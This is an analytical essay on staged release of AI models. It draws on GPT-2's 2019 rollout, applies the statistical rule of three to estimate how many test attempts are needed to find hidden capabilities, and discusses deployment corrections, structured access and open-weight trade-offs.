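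MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Cohen's argument that the delay slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this, because it built its detector by fine-tuning a different model on samples of GPT-2's text. It had published about 250,000 such samples per model in May, so outsiders could have worked on detection without the weights.

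Others objected to the reasoning behind the delay. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and wanted academics to have the full model. In his Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the researcher Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which lost most of its power to deceive once everyone knew about it. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

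Five years after the decision on how to release GPT-2, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, said that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20.

### How many attempts are enough?

GPT-2's stages had no target for how much use was enough to justify the next one. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose each attempt to get a model to show some capability has the same small probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, set this equal to 5%:

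```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits the statistician Hanley, who wrote about it in 1983. If a surgeon has done 300 operations without a particular complication, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1%.

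Suppose 50 testers each make 200 attempts and find nothing. That is 10,000 failures, so the upper bound on the success rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a public that makes a million attempts a day could still find the capability 300 times a day. The next table assumes that the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Who has access | Attempts | Expected finds | Chance of at least one find | Upper bound if nobody finds it |
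|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 testers, 200 attempts each | 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 early users, 20 attempts a day for 14 days | 280,000 | 2.8 | About 94% | About 1 in 93,000 |
| The public, for one day | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 3 in a million |

The testers would probably miss the capability, and the early users would probably find it. The public would find it about ten times a day, with the first discovery coming within a few hours on average. Doubling the testers' work would raise their chance of finding it only from 10% to 18%.

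The calculation applies to one capability at a time. If a model had 100 separate hidden capabilities with this success rate, the testers would find about ten of them. The early users would find about 94, and the public would discover the other six.

The upper bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Ten thousand failures are consistent with a success rate of 3 in 10,000, but also with a rate of zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the bound out of caution can make later decisions worse. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the failures with prior knowledge. A developer whose last three models all had some skill should expect the next one to have it too, even after 10,000 failures. If theory and earlier models both suggest that the skill is out of reach, the developer can be more confident that the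 model lacks it than the bound alone would justify.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Attempts by one person are rarely independent. A tester who words a request badly may do so in all 200 attempts. In the extreme case, where each tester keeps repeating one idea, 50 testers have made only 50 independent attempts rather than 10,000, and the upper bound rises to about 6%.

Expertise causes a similar problem. Suppose a skill appears only when the user knows a certain branch of chemistry, which one person in 5,000 does, and such a person succeeds on half of their attempts. The average success rate across all users is 1 in 10,000, so the formula gives 10,000 attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. But the chance that any of 50 randomly chosen testers knows the chemistry is only about 1%, and for 1,000 early users it is 18%. Among a million members of the public, about 200 know it.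 The number of different people therefore matters more here than the number of attempts, and one deliberately invited chemist would be more useful than the 50 testers or the 1,000 early users.

Early users who see a capability must also recognise it and report it for the developer to learn of it from them. If half of the early users who saw the capability recognised it, and a fifth of those told the developer, the developer's chance of hearing about it within 14 days would fall from 94% to about 24%.

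Better methods can also make the first stage's results obsolete, because users' failures in that stage are weak evidence about what the model can do with a scaffold built later. A first stage in which users find nothing worrying therefore can't replace the safety margins that some frameworks call for.

### Designing a stage

The chemistry example is a reason to choose a varied first group. A thousand programmers will make many attempts but probably miss what a nurse or a chess player would notice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of models like GPT-3, proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Such a board should reveal a wider range of uses and give auditors less reason to fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. It could also have vouched that the unnamed partners in the GPT-5.6 Sol preview were varied.

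Release stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. When the aim is to find capabilities, it makes more sense to count attempts and people than days. If a capability has a success rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it. At 20 attempts per person per day, 1,000 users would need 15 days and 50 testers would need 300 days.

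Smaller steps between stages also limit how many people can find a dangerous capability before the developer hears of it. A developer that goes straight from the 50 testers to the public risks up to 300 finds a day at the upper bound. If it lets in the 1,000 early users first and they find nothing either, the upper bound falls to about 11 a day. In general, if nobody finds a capability in n attempts, the upper bound is about three finds in the next n attempts, or about 30 if the next stage has ten times as many attempts.

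To do any of this, the developer has to record failures as well as successes, along with the tools, settings and inference budget used in each attempt. Full logs also let it search for earlier cases once it knows what to look for, but they raise a privacy problem, particularly if early users include hospitals or law firms. Shevlane points out that privacy-preserving ways of monitoring exist. A developer could also ask users to share only the sessions that surprised them, though it would then have to estimate the number of failures.

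Reporting needs to be easy, and the terms of access should allow uses outside the purpose of the release. Project Glasswing's terms did not. If 80% of the early users who found the capability reported it, the developer's chance of hearing about it within 14 days would be 89% instead of 24%. A bounty or a named employee who answers messages might help to achieve that reporting rate.

The developer should also decide in advance what would stop the next stage. Otherwise, the people judging whether a finding is serious enough will often be the ones who have promised customers a launch date. In August 2019 OpenAI said that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't specify how serious they would have to be. A clearer rule could halt the expansion after any confirmed gain in a dangerous field until the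 developer has repeated its tests, and require only a log entry for a harmless gain, such as skill at chess.

### Taking a model back

Stopping a release stage protects people only if the developer can also limit the access it has already given. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways to do this for a model that runs on its developer's servers: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features or filtering answers, prohibiting certain applications, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine these, for example by removing tool use for everyone except hospitals while it investigates a problem.

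One proposed procedure for handling problems with a released model is borrowed from cybersecurity. The company first models threats, sets triggers and decides who has the authority to act. It then monitors the model, applies a correction when necessary, and finally restores service and learns from what happened. Some corrections should be automatic because people would react too slowly, while others need human judgement.

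In one invented case of an elicitation gap, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour after a long period of safe use. Users find that software agents that used to stall after a few minutes now work, and start-ups build products on them. Journalists then discover that political groups have used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, with exceptions for customers such as emergency services. The agents improved although nobody had changed the model, so a developer should probably treat a large increase in users' inference budgets as a new release stage, with its own monitoring.

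Corrections get harder as more people come to depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of quick withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, and note that few people had come to depend on either. This is a good argument for a small first stage even if its users find nothing, because that is when developers can most easily change course. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that customers' contracts give developers the right to restrict a model, and that developers arrange a fallback for customers who need one.

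Shevlane calls the wider approach structured access. People can use the model without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. The developer controls who uses it and for what, and can withdraw a capability that later proves harmful. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as an example because OpenAI chose only which information to disclose, and had no such control over a model once people had downloaded it.

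One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release gives people the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. The reply is reasonable in principle, but in most cases the company still sets the rules.

Developers also have incomplete control over a hosted model. Shutting it down doesn't erase what people have already learned from it, and thieves or careless partners can release the weights. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

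### When nobody can take it back

A developer that releases open weights can't reverse any stage of the release. It also can't see how many people have tried something and failed, restrict a dangerous use, or stop people from fine-tuning away the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because most of its measures would be unenforceable. A developer of open weights therefore needs more evidence before release, including tests with fine-tuning, and has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

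If the developer first offered the model as a hosted service, a month of use by thousands of people would reveal many of the capabilities that prompts and scaffolds can bring out, and the developer could still reverse the release. It would reveal much less about what fine-tuning can bring out, unless the service let users fine-tune the model.

Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on closed models are useful. UK AISI estimates that they trail closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months. If users discover a dangerous skill in a closed model two months after its release, defenders may have another two to five months before an open model has a similar skill. A six-month first stage could take up the whole lag, though the lag may differ in other fields.

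In return, openness lets researchers inspect the model and repeat each other's results, and no company can cut off their access. Zhang argued in 2019 that openness had made AI research fast and its claims checkable. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to him, rejected the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Both can be right, because the effect of wide access depends on what the model can do. Wide access to a translation model does a lot of good and little harm, but a model that can design a pathogen might do a lot of harm and little good.

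### Release early, or hold back?

People who favour early release argue that testing beforehand soon reaches its limits. Willison quotes Clark as saying in March 2023 that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do at release, although testers had worked with it for six months. Supporters of early release think the same people would mostly repeat their ideas in another six months of laboratory testing. They would rather the public discovered a skill while it is still weak than met several years of progress all at once. They also argue that early release gives defenders practice and lets developers rely on evidence of what people do instead of forecasts. Clark thinks such forecasts are often badly timed.

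People who would hold a model back until testing is adequate point out that the public bears the risk of this learning. A company that waits can still release a model next month, but it can't undo an attack. They can also argue that testers don't depend on luck as much as the rule of three assumes. In fields already known to be dangerous, a developer can hire specialists, fine-tune the model and remove its refusals. Even Zhang, who wanted GPT-2 released, thought society had to restrict access to sufficiently destructive technology.

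The choice of release stages depends largely on who finds a capability first and how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose ten users a day discover a dangerous skill. One in ten reports it, and one in a thousand wants to cause serious harm with it. On average, the first report will arrive after one day, and the first malicious user will find the skill after 100 days. If the developer takes a week after the first report to restrict the skill, there is about an 8% chance that someone malicious will have found it by then.

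An 8% risk is probably worth taking if the harm is a new kind of spam, but not if it is a pandemic. The risk is higher if criminals search for the skill deliberately, because they will then make up more than one in a thousand of the people who find it. With open weights, the developer can't restrict the skill at all, so someone malicious will eventually find it.

Early release is therefore easier to defend when the developer hosts the model, most people who find a new capability report it, a single misuse does limited damage, and defenders can quickly fix the weakness it exploits. It is also easier to defend when others could soon build the same thing. GPT-2 met several of these conditions despite its open weights, because its likely harms were limited and reproducing it cost about $50,000. Holding back makes more sense when one successful misuse could kill many people or when nobody could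 withdraw the model after release.

However, "until testing is adequate" can't mean until the statistics rule out any chance that users will find the skill. If the public makes a million attempts a day, testers would need more than a billion failures in a row to bring the upper bound on expected finds in a year below one. For the worst dangers, a developer has to rely on deliberate attempts to bring out the skill and on safeguards that would still work if users found it.
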